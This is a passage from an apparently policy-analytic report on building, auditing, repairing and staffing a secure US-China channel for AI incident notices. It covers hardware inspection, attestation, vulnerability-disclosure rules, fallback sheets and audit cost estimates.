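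That procedure mainly protected the host. Arms-control specialists call this *certification*, in which the host makes sure that the equipment is safe and neither stores nor transmits secrets. The inspectors worry instead that the host has altered the equipment to give false readings, and their checks against this are called *authentication*. With a shared machine, each government has both worries, so neither can accept storage that the other controls alone.

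Joint custody means nobody can reach the machine unless people from both sides are present. Each government fits its own lock and seal, records the seal's unique markings, and points its own camera at the door. American and European laboratories have rehearsed similar methods for warheads, including simple tamper-proofing in an exercise called Letterpress.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would place the computers that analyse a country's data inside an outer room run by people whom that country trusts. Those people could block unauthorised signals and check that the operators' screens show only what they should. This division of work would also suit a shared machine, but both governments would need to control what leaves the room because the machine would hold secrets from both.

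A broken seal shows that somebody has opened the machine, but by then the intruder may have copied the secrets. The governments should therefore load their lists just before each comparison and destroy the memory afterwards, so that the machine contains no secrets while it is in storage.

### What a microscope can find in a chip

Inspectors can open a machine, compare its circuit board with the drawings, and look for extra parts. A hidden change to the circuits inside a chip, known as a hardware Trojan, is much harder to find.

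*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) outlines the most thorough method. Technicians polish or etch away the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with those of a known-good chip, called a *golden chip*. This destroys the chip being inspected. *EVHA* (2022) proposes software that searches such pictures for added, missing or changed cells, the small standard blocks designers use to build a circuit.

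*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that if the factory itself is under suspicion, none of its chips can serve as the trusted reference, or golden chip, and that destroying a few to inspect them does not clear the whole batch. Inspectors can instead compare the pictures with the design, but commercial chipmakers rarely publish their designs, which gives the open processor designs that CATALINK favours a practical advantage.

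Technicians can also test a chip without destroying it by measuring signals such as its power use. *Two Countermeasures* reports that such measurements can typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the original design. In a chip with a billion transistors, a Trojan of just under 100,000 transistors would go unnoticed even at the ten-thousandth limit.

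Some Trojans add no transistors. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a factory could sabotage a random-number generator based on Intel's design by changing only the doping, the impurities that determine how transistors behave. The change could reduce the number of unpredictable bits from 128 to 32, and the output still passed standard tests for randomness. Ordinary pictures of the wiring would not reveal it. Other researchers later found such changes by using an electron microscope to examine the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, high-quality pictures of that layer cost 16 times as much as those of a metal layer.

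Pictures of a chip's circuits don't show software stored as electric charge. Inspectors have to read the memory that holds it separately, and a sabotaged chip could return a clean copy instead of the code it runs.

Arms-control researchers have responded by avoiding modern chips. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) argues that nobody can yet fully inspect circuits with parts smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. Its system uses analog circuits to distinguish highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake without revealing other information about the warhead's isotopes. This makes the system less flexible, because engineers have to physically change the components to measure something else.

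Old digital chips might suit encryption, though analog circuits wouldn't. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a warhead-inspection device built around the 6502, a 1975 processor with only a few thousand transistors. The processor's parts are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, and enthusiasts have mapped the whole chip from photographs.

A 6502 could handle the four-field notice. The main calculation in Poly1305, the method that makes the authentication tag, multiplies two numbers of at most 17 bytes, which takes no more than 17 × 17 = 289 one-byte multiplications. At about 200 steps each, that is about 57,800 steps, or 0.06 seconds at the chip's original speed of a million steps a second. Even with the remaining arithmetic, the tag would be ready within a second.

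Precursor, a handheld device that Huang helped design, uses newer parts. He writes on bunniestudios that users can easily inspect its keyboard, display and main circuit board, and that it can generate its own secret keys without a factory tool. Its processor runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture. A factory has trouble tampering with the part that will handle keys because it doesn't know where on the chip the owner will put it. But the FPGA is far too complex for inspectors to examine completely.

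### Remote attestation

Chipmakers offer a way to check what a distant machine is running without visiting it. In *remote attestation*, a chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded:

1. The maker puts a secret signing key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software.
3. The distant government sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
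4. The chip signs the hash together with that number.
5. The government checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the hash with the agreed one.

A hash signed by the machine's chip is better evidence than an unsigned one. If the key stays inside the chip and the chip calculates the hash from the software actually running, a different program on the same machine could not produce the signature.

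Both conditions depend on the chip's maker. If an American company made the chip, Beijing would have to believe that the company had kept no copy of the key and had certified no key outside a genuine chip. A single false certificate would let its holder sign the agreed hash on a computer running any software. Beijing would also have to believe that the American government would never order the company to issue one. Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip.

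Many products combine attestation with a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated commercial secure enclaves. A government has physical access to its own machine and can work on the enclave in a state laboratory for as long as it likes.

The governments could run the same program on an American chip and a Chinese chip and accept the answer only if both chips produced the same one. This would guard against a wrong answer much as using two independent compilers does. It would make secrets less safe, though, because both chips would have to read both governments' lists, and either could leak them. The guards would have to make sure that only the accepted answer left the room.

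With a sound protocol, the four-field notice doesn't need attestation. Attestation could still be useful as an extra check on a government's own equipment, for example to alert Washington if an intruder had changed the software on a machine at a remote office.

### Inspectable hardware in AI agreements

Proposals for verifying limits on AI development face the same difficulty with far larger machines. Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of forbidden material, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical difference between permitted and prohibited computations. It discusses putting programmable controls on AI chips to enforce rules agreed by several countries. The work could take several years, and the paper suggests an American defence contract could direct the chipmaker Nvidia to help. China would then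 have to trust controls from an American company, unless its own experts could inspect them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors evaluate the chip designs, then check that a few randomly selected finished chips match them. It warns that the inspectors may need to repeat such tests many times during design. The random selection works as it does with the ten machines, but checking an advanced AI chip against its design is much harder than checking a 6502.

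*Verifying International Agreements on AI* avoids some of this difficulty by placing simpler devices outside the AI chips to record a random sample of the data passing between computers. The country under inspection would watch the devices being made and assembled, scan all of them, and take a random few apart. The inspecting side could use its own trusted suppliers and tamper-evident cases. Both governments would therefore examine these small devices instead of the whole data centre.

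These methods differ in readiness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though it needs a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an auditing framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues whose highest level includes hardware attestation and destructive testing of samples. They consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

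The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires owners to switch off any hardware that nobody can verify well enough, and inspectors to keep confirming that it stays off. Two governments could apply this rule to a shared machine for comparing incident lists, because a comparison can wait. A channel for urgent warnings must stay open, so the two governments should agree in advance on a backup, such as a telephone line with named officials at each end, in case one side stops trusting its device.

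## Flaws found during or after the audit

A flaw that an auditor finds in shared code is present in both governments' machines. The auditor's government can report the flaw so that both sides can repair it, or keep it secret, which may give its intelligence service a way into the rival's machines. A mutual audit assigns each country's best experts to look for such flaws, and each government decides whether to disclose what its own experts find.

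Beijing would gain fairly little by exploiting a flaw in the notice program. It is the intended reader of Washington's notices and holds a copy of the same pads, so it has nothing to gain by stealing either. A flaw would be worth keeping secret mainly if it let Beijing take over the American machine and reach other systems from there.

### When silence pays

Suppose a government gains 4 points by using a flaw, and the victim of a break-in loses 10. The points are invented, and only their ratio matters. Assume that Washington has found a flaw, and that Beijing would also keep quiet about any flaw it could use.

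| What happens | Flaw only in Beijing's program | Flaw in shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Washington reports it | 0 | 0 |
| Washington keeps quiet and Beijing never finds it | +4 | +4 |
| Washington keeps quiet and Beijing finds it too | 0, because Beijing repairs its own program | 4 − 10 = −6, because each uses it against the other |

If the chance that Beijing finds the flaw is q, staying silent is worth 4 × (1 − q) on average with separate implementations, which is never a loss. With shared code, it is worth 4 × (1 − q) − 6 × q, or 4 − 10q, so Washington does better by reporting the flaw when q exceeds 40%.

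In the earlier example of two review teams, Beijing's team found two thirds of the flaws on Washington's list. At that rate, Washington loses 2.7 points on average by staying silent about a flaw. If the flaw is obscure and Beijing has only a 10% chance of finding it (q = 10%), Washington gains 3 points by staying silent. Sharing code therefore discourages governments from hoarding ordinary flaws but not obscure ones. It also does nothing about a trapdoor like the one in Dual_EC, which is useless without a secret number.

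The table also overstates the benefit of shared code. Neither side can check what the other is running, so Washington could secretly repair its own copy and leave Beijing's exposed, which would remove the 10-point loss. Silence is also safer with an honest partner. If Beijing would report the flaw as soon as it found it, the −6 becomes 0 and Washington loses nothing by waiting.

The governments have more control over the 4 points a break-in is worth than over each other's honesty. If the incident machine holds no other secrets and connects to nothing but the line, a break-in might be worth only 1 point, and staying silent about a flaw is no longer worthwhile once q passes 10%.

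Criminals and other states can find the flaw too, which raises the risk of keeping it. In 2017, researchers at RAND estimated that outsiders rediscover about 6% of a stock of secret flaws within a year, while Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15% to 20%. A flaw takes more than eight years to reach the 40% threshold at 6% a year, and a little over two years at 20%. Both estimates predate current AI systems.

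### The American and Chinese rules

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence, police or military use. The White House's November 2017 charter for the process, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, makes disclosure the default unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw. Agencies can also take intermediate steps, such as telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

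According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), ten executive-branch organisations sit on the review board, including the CIA and the Defense Department, and the NSA runs its secretariat. Members are told about a flaw within one business day, and the board generally decides within two weeks. Threatpost reported that if the board chooses disclosure, officials tell the maker within seven business days "when possible". The maker may therefore wait more than three weeks to learn of the flaw.

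ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, counts 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year. The government had known about ten of them since earlier years, when it first considered whether to disclose them. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 had been patched. The public figures don't include how many flaws the government kept secret, and Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that loopholes let agencies withhold some flaws from review.

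China's rules took effect in September 2021. A company that provides a network product must report flaws in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days, according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021). Duan and Xie list no such duty for companies that just run networks, and say the rules only encourage other organisations and individuals to report.

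Other experts read the duty more broadly. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, confirm that the two-day limit still applies and say it also covers network operators. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, say the duty also covers flaws in products that a company uses. The regulators' conduct supports a broad reading. In 2021 they suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not reported a flaw in Log4j, an open-source component that Alibaba had not written.

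The state has continued to tighten this system. Yicai's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reports that a first group of 18 platforms that collect flaws from researchers signed a code of conduct on 10 November. MIIT's reporting platform had organised its drafting.

Cary and Del Rosso found that MIIT shares the reports with the national computer emergency centre, whose partners with access include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it has access to them. Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more unknown flaws after the rules began, though Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish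 a trend.

Neither system works well for a jointly owned program. Under the VEP, Washington would disclose a flaw to the program's maker, which here is partly the Chinese government, and an agency could easily claim an overriding interest in withholding it. China bars researchers from giving details of an unpublished flaw to anyone overseas except the product's provider, so a Chinese contractor who found a flaw in the seL4 kernel could tell the kernel's developers but perhaps not the American audit team.

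The two governments should therefore name themselves joint providers of the program and agree to report any flaw in it, or in its trusted base, to both teams within a day. Each government would have to exempt these flaws from its own procedures. Neither could prove that the other had complied, because a team that hides a flaw looks the same as one that missed it.

### Proposing and reviewing a repair

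Either government should be able to propose a repair, and outsiders should be able to report flaws to both governments at once. Each proposal should contain the smallest change that removes the flaw and, where possible, an input that triggers it. A government that wants the channel out of service could overwhelm the other with trivial proposals. Limiting each side to one open proposal at a time, except for flaws it can demonstrate, would prevent this.

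Engineers usually review the difference alone, a list of the lines that a change removes and adds. To repair the faulty check on the notice's spare bits, a programmer only has to add a pair of brackets:

`if ((last & 127) != 0) reject();`

A small code change can be quick to approve and still do great damage elsewhere. In 2006 a Debian developer removed a little code from the distribution's copy of OpenSSL because a checking tool had produced warnings about it. The code supplied randomness, and without it, for almost two years, affected machines could make only about 32,768 different keys of each common type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

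People can read just the changes if machines recheck everything else. Each government should rerun every proof and test on the whole program after every change. If the repair alters the specification, officials must also agree to the new text. To correct the leap-year mistake, for instance, they would extend the permitted range of minutes by a day, which would still fit in the time field.

A reviewer who wants to stall can keep asking questions, so the rules can set a deadline and require every objection to identify a line of code or a property that fails. But a missed deadline can't count as approval, because a government would then be running code it had never accepted. If the flaw is serious, both sides should switch to a simpler channel, prepared in advance, when the deadline passes.

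Once both teams approve a fix, they rebuild the program and compare hashes as before. Either team could cause a delay by announcing a false hash, unless it has to hand over the matching binary, as in the compiler test.

### Two signatures to install, one to withdraw

Because each machine accepts only a binary signed by both governments, either government can veto a repair. A government that was exploiting a flaw could keep it unpatched by not signing the repaired binary.

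The governments can limit the damage by requiring two signatures to install a version and only one to withdraw it. Washington could then stop both machines from using a version it considered dangerous, and the channel would move to its fallback. A hostile government could abuse this power, but it could already cut off the channel by unplugging its own machine.

Lost keys could block repairs as well. Each government could give signing keys to five officials and require any three of them to sign for its approval. A thief would then need three keys, and a repair could go ahead while two officials were ill or travelling. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010), by Justin Samuel and colleagues, recommends such thresholds for ordinary software updates.

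### The version log and the way back

Both governments should keep a log of every version, with the hashes of its source code and binary, the reason for the change, and the dates of the report, the approvals and the installation. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in entry 4, and correcting entry 4 would change the hash of every entry after it. Officials can therefore confirm that they hold the same complete history by comparing only the hash of the latest entry.

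One government could refuse to sign an entry, but the other would still have its own copy with the date it reported the flaw. A public log would put more pressure on a slow government and let outsiders study each repair. It would also show attackers where each flaw was, so the governments should publish the details only after both have installed the repair.

Old versions remain dangerous because their signatures stay valid. An intruder who can't forge a signature could still reinstall version 7, which both governments signed before anyone knew about its flaw. To prevent this, each machine stores the highest version number it has run in a hardware counter that can only increase, and rejects anything lower. If version 8 turns out to be worse than version 7, the governments have to reissue version 7's code as version 9 and sign it again.

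If the counter accepts any higher number, a party can block every later update, including repairs, by getting a version with the largest possible number approved. The machine should therefore accept only the next number in order.

Finally, a government might sign a repair but never install it. The other side can check installation for some flaws. After the spare-bit repair, Washington could send an agreed test message with one of the spare bits set and ask Beijing to confirm that its machine rejected the message. Beijing could still lie about the result or run the test on a different machine.

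### Huawei's old operating system

Even cooperative owners can take years to install a repair. Many of Huawei's circuit boards in British networks ran an old version of another company's operating system, which was due to lose mainstream support in 2020. In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board and the phone companies told Huawei that relying on that version in the long term was unacceptable.

By the end of 2019, Huawei and the phone companies had repaired 17% of the affected boards. They repaired another 35% during 2020, bringing the total to 52% about two years after the demand. A further 23% dropped out of the repair plan in 2020 because they reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% to repair in 2021.

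The circuit boards were scattered across the country, and engineers often had to visit them in person. The HCSEC Oversight Board called the progress in 2020 remarkable, given the pandemic, but still saw a national-scale risk. Repairing code went faster. In 2019, HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line equipment. Huawei had fixed them all by the end of 2020, in part by rewriting the faulty code, which HCSEC then re-examined.

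An incident channel has perhaps two machines in each capital, counting spares, so installing a fix should take only hours. The governments could still find themselves depending on a component that its supplier has abandoned, so they should use only components whose source code both hold and can maintain themselves.

### A flaw during an incident

Suppose nobody has corrected the leap-year mistake, and on 31 December 2028 an American laboratory loses control of an AI system. The program rejects the notice because the time is out of range. Officials have three options.

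The governments can keep running the flawed version. It accepts no time later than 23:59 on 30 December, so the sender puts that time in the notice and gives Beijing the correct one by telephone. This works because everybody understands the flaw and its effect is harmless. Continuing to use the software would be reckless if the flaw let an intruder forge notices, because Beijing could not tell a real warning from a fake one.

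Washington and Beijing can patch the program without a full review. Washington can't do this alone, because Beijing's copy would also reject the notice. Three in the afternoon in Washington is four in the morning in Beijing, so tired people would be approving a change in the middle of a crisis. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A saboteur who knew of a flaw could also keep it secret until an emergency, then offer a "repair" containing a backdoor.

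The governments can also fall back on a simpler channel. Both could hold matching sealed sheets, with a random six-digit code on each sheet for each of the five incident categories. To report an incident, an official would phone the other government and read out the code for that category, and both sides would then destroy the sheet. A caller who guesses has a five in a million chance of naming a valid code, and using AI to imitate an official's voice doesn't improve those odds. The sheets need no software, so a flaw in the program can't affect them, but the method fails if nobody answers the phone.

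If a flaw is harmless, the quickest option is to continue with a known workaround. If it affects forgery or control of the machine, the governments should fall back on the sheets until they have completed a normal review. A rushed patch makes sense only if the sheets have failed too. The governments should rehearse the fallback regularly, because either one could force the other onto a weaker channel just by reporting a serious flaw.

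### Repairs at the pace of AI discovery

AI systems now find flaws faster than people repair them. In May, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that one AI model had discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws, over 99% of which were unpatched when disclosed. The US government has responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. Mayer Brown (2026) dates it to 14 July and traces it to an executive order in June. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War manage it.

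American companies may therefore report a flaw in a borrowed component to Gold Eagle while Chinese companies report it to MIIT, and the joint audit team may hear from neither. The Treasury is well placed to pass on such reports because its secretary, Bessent, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue.

A slow approval process will fall behind as new flaws are found. If each repair takes two weeks to review and the governments review one at a time, they can approve 26 a year. If AI systems find three relevant flaws a month, ten repairs will be waiting at the end of the first year. Combining repairs into a monthly release clears the queue, but a flaw found just after the list closes waits a month before its two-week review begins. The governments would therefore need a separate route for urgent repairs. They can shorten the queue most by leaving components out of the program.

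Approval should also expire, because a program that passed every AI review in 2026 may fail one by next year's models. Each government should repeat its review whenever a much better model appears. Both governments should install any patch within hours of each other, because an attacker can use AI to compare the old and new versions and exploit unpatched machines.

Faster discovery also changes the value of keeping a flaw secret. If somebody else has a 10% chance of finding the flaw each month, the cumulative chance passes the 40% threshold in the fifth month instead of after several years. This gives a government more reason to report the flaw, but if it has decided to keep the flaw secret, it also has more reason to use it quickly.

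## How much audit effort an AI incident channel would need

An incident notice has to arrive within minutes, but the two governments can audit the program that sends it months beforehand. Only an urgent repair would force auditors to rush, and the governments can avoid that by falling back on their sealed sheets. The audit mainly has to keep up with AI development, because a channel that takes years to approve may not be ready until after the incidents it was meant for.

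The channel is already late. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI when the two governments met in Woodside, California, in 2023. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that three years later, Bessent still described a direct alert channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A three-year audit would double that delay, while an audit of a few months would add little to it.

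### How fast people can read code

The time needed to read a program depends on four numbers:

hours = (lines ÷ lines per hour) × readers × passes

Michael Fagan of IBM, who introduced formal code inspections in 1976, gave rates of roughly 100 to 150 lines an hour. In 2009, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed records from programmers who had reviewed their own work. They found that reviewing was effective at 200 lines an hour or slower, when programmers caught more than half of their defects. None of these reviewers was looking for a flaw that a rival had hidden, so 100 lines an hour is a reasonable starting point for a mutual audit.

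Suppose each government supplies three readers, and all six read the program three times: once to understand it, once to compare it with the specification, and once to look for deception. At 100 lines an hour, a 5,000-line program would take 5,000 ÷ 100 × 6 × 3 = 900 hours. If one person works 1,700 hours a year after holidays and sickness, that is about half a person-year. A 100,000-line program would take 18,000 hours, or more than ten person-years.

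After a 2006 study of programmers at Cisco, the software company SmartBear advised reading code for no more than 60 to 90 minutes at a time. With breaks, a person can probably manage at most four hours of careful reading a day for weeks. At that pace, six people would finish the small program in seven and a half weeks and the large one in about three and a half years.

Commercial audits take much less effort. In 2016, two engineers from the French company Quarkslab spent 32 person-days on VeraCrypt, a disk-encryption program, and found eight critical vulnerabilities. That is about 256 hours of work, enough for six readers to read only 1,400 lines three times. VeraCrypt is many times larger, so the engineers had to concentrate on selected parts.

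SRL's *Reproducible Builds Baseline Security Assurance* (2025), an audit of diffoscope and two related tools, took 11 weeks from the first meeting to the final report. Its three authors, working full time, would have spent at most 1,320 hours on it. They gave diffoscope the highest priority and concentrated on the code that handles complicated file formats. They found no high-severity or critical issues, but said they could not guarantee they had found every vulnerability. Two governments could commission an audit of this kind for an early opinion, but it would be a weak basis for trusting a rival's code.

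### Four designs

The simplest design is the four-field notice with one-time pads. Its program fills in four bytes, XORs them with a pad, calculates a Poly1305 tag and tracks used pads. TweetNaCl, a cryptographic library that includes Poly1305, fits in 100 tweets of 140 characters, so 1,000 lines should be enough for the whole notice program.

A channel for encrypted text needs more code. The Linux version of WireGuard, which encrypts traffic between computers, has under 4,000 lines, not counting the ciphers. Monocypher, a small library of ciphers and related methods, has under 2,000. A text program could do without some features of both, so 5,000 lines is a plausible size. n2vi's proof of concept, written to explore "just how small" a hotline can be, keeps message handling separate from the network program. If the network program handles only encrypted messages, auditors can concentrate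 on the message-handling code.

The program must also display Chinese and English, which could easily make it larger. In 2015, a text message containing a particular string of characters could crash an iPhone. The governments could reduce the risk of similar bugs by allowing only a fixed list of characters and printing messages in one plain typeface.

To compare confidential incident lists, the governments could use *private set intersection*, a method that reveals only the entries on both lists. In one common version, each side turns its entries into numbers with an agreed hash and chooses a secret exponent:

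1. Washington raises each of its numbers to its secret power, a, and sends the results to Beijing.
2. Beijing raises them to its own secret power, b, and returns them.
3. They repeat this for Beijing's list, with Beijing going first.
4. They compare the two sets of results. An incident on both lists gives the same number, because (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a.

Suppose an incident's hash is 2, a = 3 and b = 5, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Washington sends 2^3 = 8, which Beijing turns into 8^5 = 16. Beijing sends 2^5 = 9, which Washington turns into 9^3 = 16, so the two entries match. With numbers of a realistic size, neither side can work out the other's unmatched entries.

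A government can still cheat by adding guesses to its list. The four-field notice allows only 5,256,000 different real incidents, so Beijing could list them all and learn every entry on Washington's list. At 10,000 entries a second, Beijing could prepare its list in less than nine minutes. The specification would have to limit the length of each list, and auditors who read only the code would not notice if that limit were missing from the specification. The two sides would also have to record incidents identically, because a difference of one minute in the time field would prevent a match.

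A comparison program might have 20,000 lines of code, including arithmetic on large numbers, networking and the rules against cheating. This is a guess, and the true figure could be a third of that or three times as high.

The last design puts both lists into a chipmaker's secure enclave. The program that compares them could be very short, but it would depend on the maker's development tools, drivers and attestation software. These might total 100,000 lines, which is also a guess. A general toolkit for secure computation, which lets two machines calculate almost any agreed function without exchanging their data in readable form, could be about as large.

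| Design | Assumed lines | Low estimate (hours) | Central estimate (hours) | High estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time-pad notices | 1,000 | 40 | 180 | 640 |
| Encrypted text | 5,000 | 200 | 900 | 3,200 |
| Private comparison | 20,000 | 800 | 3,600 | 12,800 |
| Vendor's enclave | 100,000 | 4,000 | 18,000 | 64,000 |

The low estimate assumes four readers, two passes and 200 lines an hour, and the high estimate assumes eight readers, four passes and 50 lines an hour. Changing all three assumptions multiplies the effort by 16, whereas moving from the smallest design to the largest multiplies it by 100. Even the low estimate for the enclave is above the high estimate for encrypted text, so the governments should decide what the channel will do before they decide how many people will read the code.

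The enclave estimate also leaves out the processor's internal code. Chipmakers generally do not publish this code, so adding more auditors would not help.

### What proofs would add

At seL4's cost of about $350 a line, proofs would cost $350,000 for the notice program, $1.75 million for encrypted text, $7 million for private comparison and $35 million for the enclave's software. The last figure is probably much too low, because the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. If the specification grows in step with the code, and engineers prove the program in one piece, the cost for L lines is:

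$350 × L² ÷ 8,500

The formula gives about $1 million for 5,000 lines and $412 million for 100,000. For the notice program, it gives only $41,000, which would hardly pay for setting up the tools, so it is a poor guide to very small programs. But it shows why nobody should plan to verify the enclave's software as a single piece.

Heiser and colleagues think seL4's cost per line may be justified for a stable component that many others depend on, but is too high for most systems. CryptoProver's proofs for a library cost under $500, which suggests that AI systems have made proofs far cheaper since then. If this continues, most of the remaining work will be agreeing on the specification.

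### The rest of the machine

The notice program could run directly on a simple processor without an operating system. The text program would probably need one, and a mainstream operating system would add far more code to audit than the program itself contains. Linux's scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next, has grown from around 11,000 lines in 2011 to over 30,000, according to Heiser and colleagues. Reading the scheduler alone to the same standard would take 5,400 hours, six times as long as reading the text program.

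The seL4 kernel and a few drivers might come to 12,000 lines, which would take 2,160 hours to audit. The governments could save some of this time by rechecking the kernel's proofs instead. But Heiser and colleagues report that several projects using seL4 seem to have been abandoned after a few years, and they blame the deep expertise the kernel requires, so the governments should recruit people who have already built something with seL4.

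The compiler could take even longer to check. If the programs from hex0 to tcc come to 100,000 lines, reading them to the full standard would take 18,000 hours. The governments might accept a lighter check, in which four people each read the code once at 200 lines an hour. That would take 2,000 hours in total, and diverse double-compiling would provide some protection against a backdoor in the compiler's binary.

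The notice program is small enough for auditors to avoid this work by reading its binary. If each line of C becomes about five machine instructions, there are about 5,000 to check. At 100 instructions an hour, six readers could each read them three times in a total of 900 hours. Each government should write its own disassembler for this, because Thompson's altered disassembler hid the extra instructions.

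The totals below assume that six people spend four weeks agreeing on the notice specification and eight weeks on the text specification. Six other people, all hardware specialists, spend the same amount of time inspecting machines. Testing, running analysis tools and writing reports take as long as all the reading.

| Task | One-time-pad notices (hours) | Encrypted text (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the specification | 960 | 1,920 |
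| Reading the source code | 180 | 900 |
| Reading the binary or checking the compiler | 900 | 2,000 |
| Reading the operating system | 0 | 2,160 |
| Tests, tools and reports | 1,080 | 5,060 |
| Inspecting the hardware | 960 | 1,920 |
| **Total** | **4,080** | **13,960** |

Auditing the notice program would take about 2.4 person-years, and auditing the text program about 8.2. At $250,000 per person-year, including overheads, these audits would cost about $600,000 and $2 million. By comparison, the CATALINK workshop expected a prototype of its handheld device to cost at least $10 million.

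Reading the source code accounts for about 5% of either total. The estimates for hardware and the specification are the least reliable, because a suspicious chip could occupy specialists for months and one political disagreement over the specification could use up the whole four weeks.

If hardware inspection runs alongside the reading, six readers could finish the notice audit in about 13 weeks and the text audit in just under a year. Both governments should use people who already have security clearance, because vetting HCSEC's recruits usually took six months, twice as long as the notice audit.

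### Yearly upkeep

Two engineers in each country would be a sensible minimum for maintaining the channel, since one may be ill or on holiday when a flaw appears. Together they would work four person-years each year, more than the first audit of the notice program. They would mainly check repairs, repeat the AI reviews, rebuild the program and rehearse the fallback. VOA quotes Triolo as saying that the channel would probably need some dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

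The governments also have to staff the channel. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes slightly more than five full-time employees in each capital. Over five years, staffing both capitals would take more than 50 person-years, compared with 2.4 for auditing the notice program.

### What to build first

Auditors would struggle to keep up with AI during the long audits. The reported number of flaws found by a single AI model rose from more than 500 in February 2026 to thousands in May. The counting methods differed, but the figures suggest how much an auditor's tools can change in three months. The notice audit would take about three months, and reading the enclave's software would take 14 times as long.

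A model released after the audit can recheck 1,000 lines quickly, and people can investigate every report it produces. With 100,000 lines, it could easily produce more reports than six people can handle. The governments should therefore start with the smallest useful channel and add to it:

1. *Immediately:* named officials at each end, a telephone line and the sealed sheets. This stage needs no new software.
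2. *After about three months of auditing:* the four-field notice, with regular drills.
3. *About a year later:* encrypted text, if the same team audits it next.
4. *Later still:* private comparison of incident lists, once both countries record incidents in the same way.

Each stage should have its own machine and keys. If the text program ran on the notice machine, auditors would have to examine the notice program again, and a flaw in the code that displays Chinese characters might expose the pads. Separate machines also let the governments withdraw a newer function without losing the older ones. Until the text program is ready, governments can use a notice to tell officials to expect details through an embassy.

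The governments can leave the enclave out of the plan. It would take the most effort to audit, and its only advantage over private comparison is that it can handle more complicated questions about the two lists.

Starting small also makes political sense, because interest in a channel can come and go quickly, and a three-month audit is more likely to finish before interest fades. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but it hadn't seemed particularly interested. He said this had changed "in the past few weeks", after the debut of Anthropic's powerful Mythos model.

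*Security at Extreme Scales* (Grosse, 2019) makes a related argument about the systems that control nuclear weapons. Much recent progress in security has come from finding and patching flaws in widely used software. For the highest security needs, Grosse instead recommends hardening small systems, as a joint effort "even between adversaries".

### Calls that nobody answered

A sceptic could object that US-China hotlines usually fail because one government chooses not to use them, and that none of this work addresses that problem. China did not answer American calls after the 1999 embassy bombing or the 2001 air collision. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that the line had rung for hours in an empty room.

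More recent cases follow the same pattern. Karson and Koh write that China left the Defense Telephone Link dormant in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. China never formally suspended it, but cancelled several related military dialogues in retaliation. The link was dormant again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. After an American fighter shot it down, China's defence ministry refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

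Distrust has affected the AI talks too. Four people who attended the 2024 meeting in Switzerland told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

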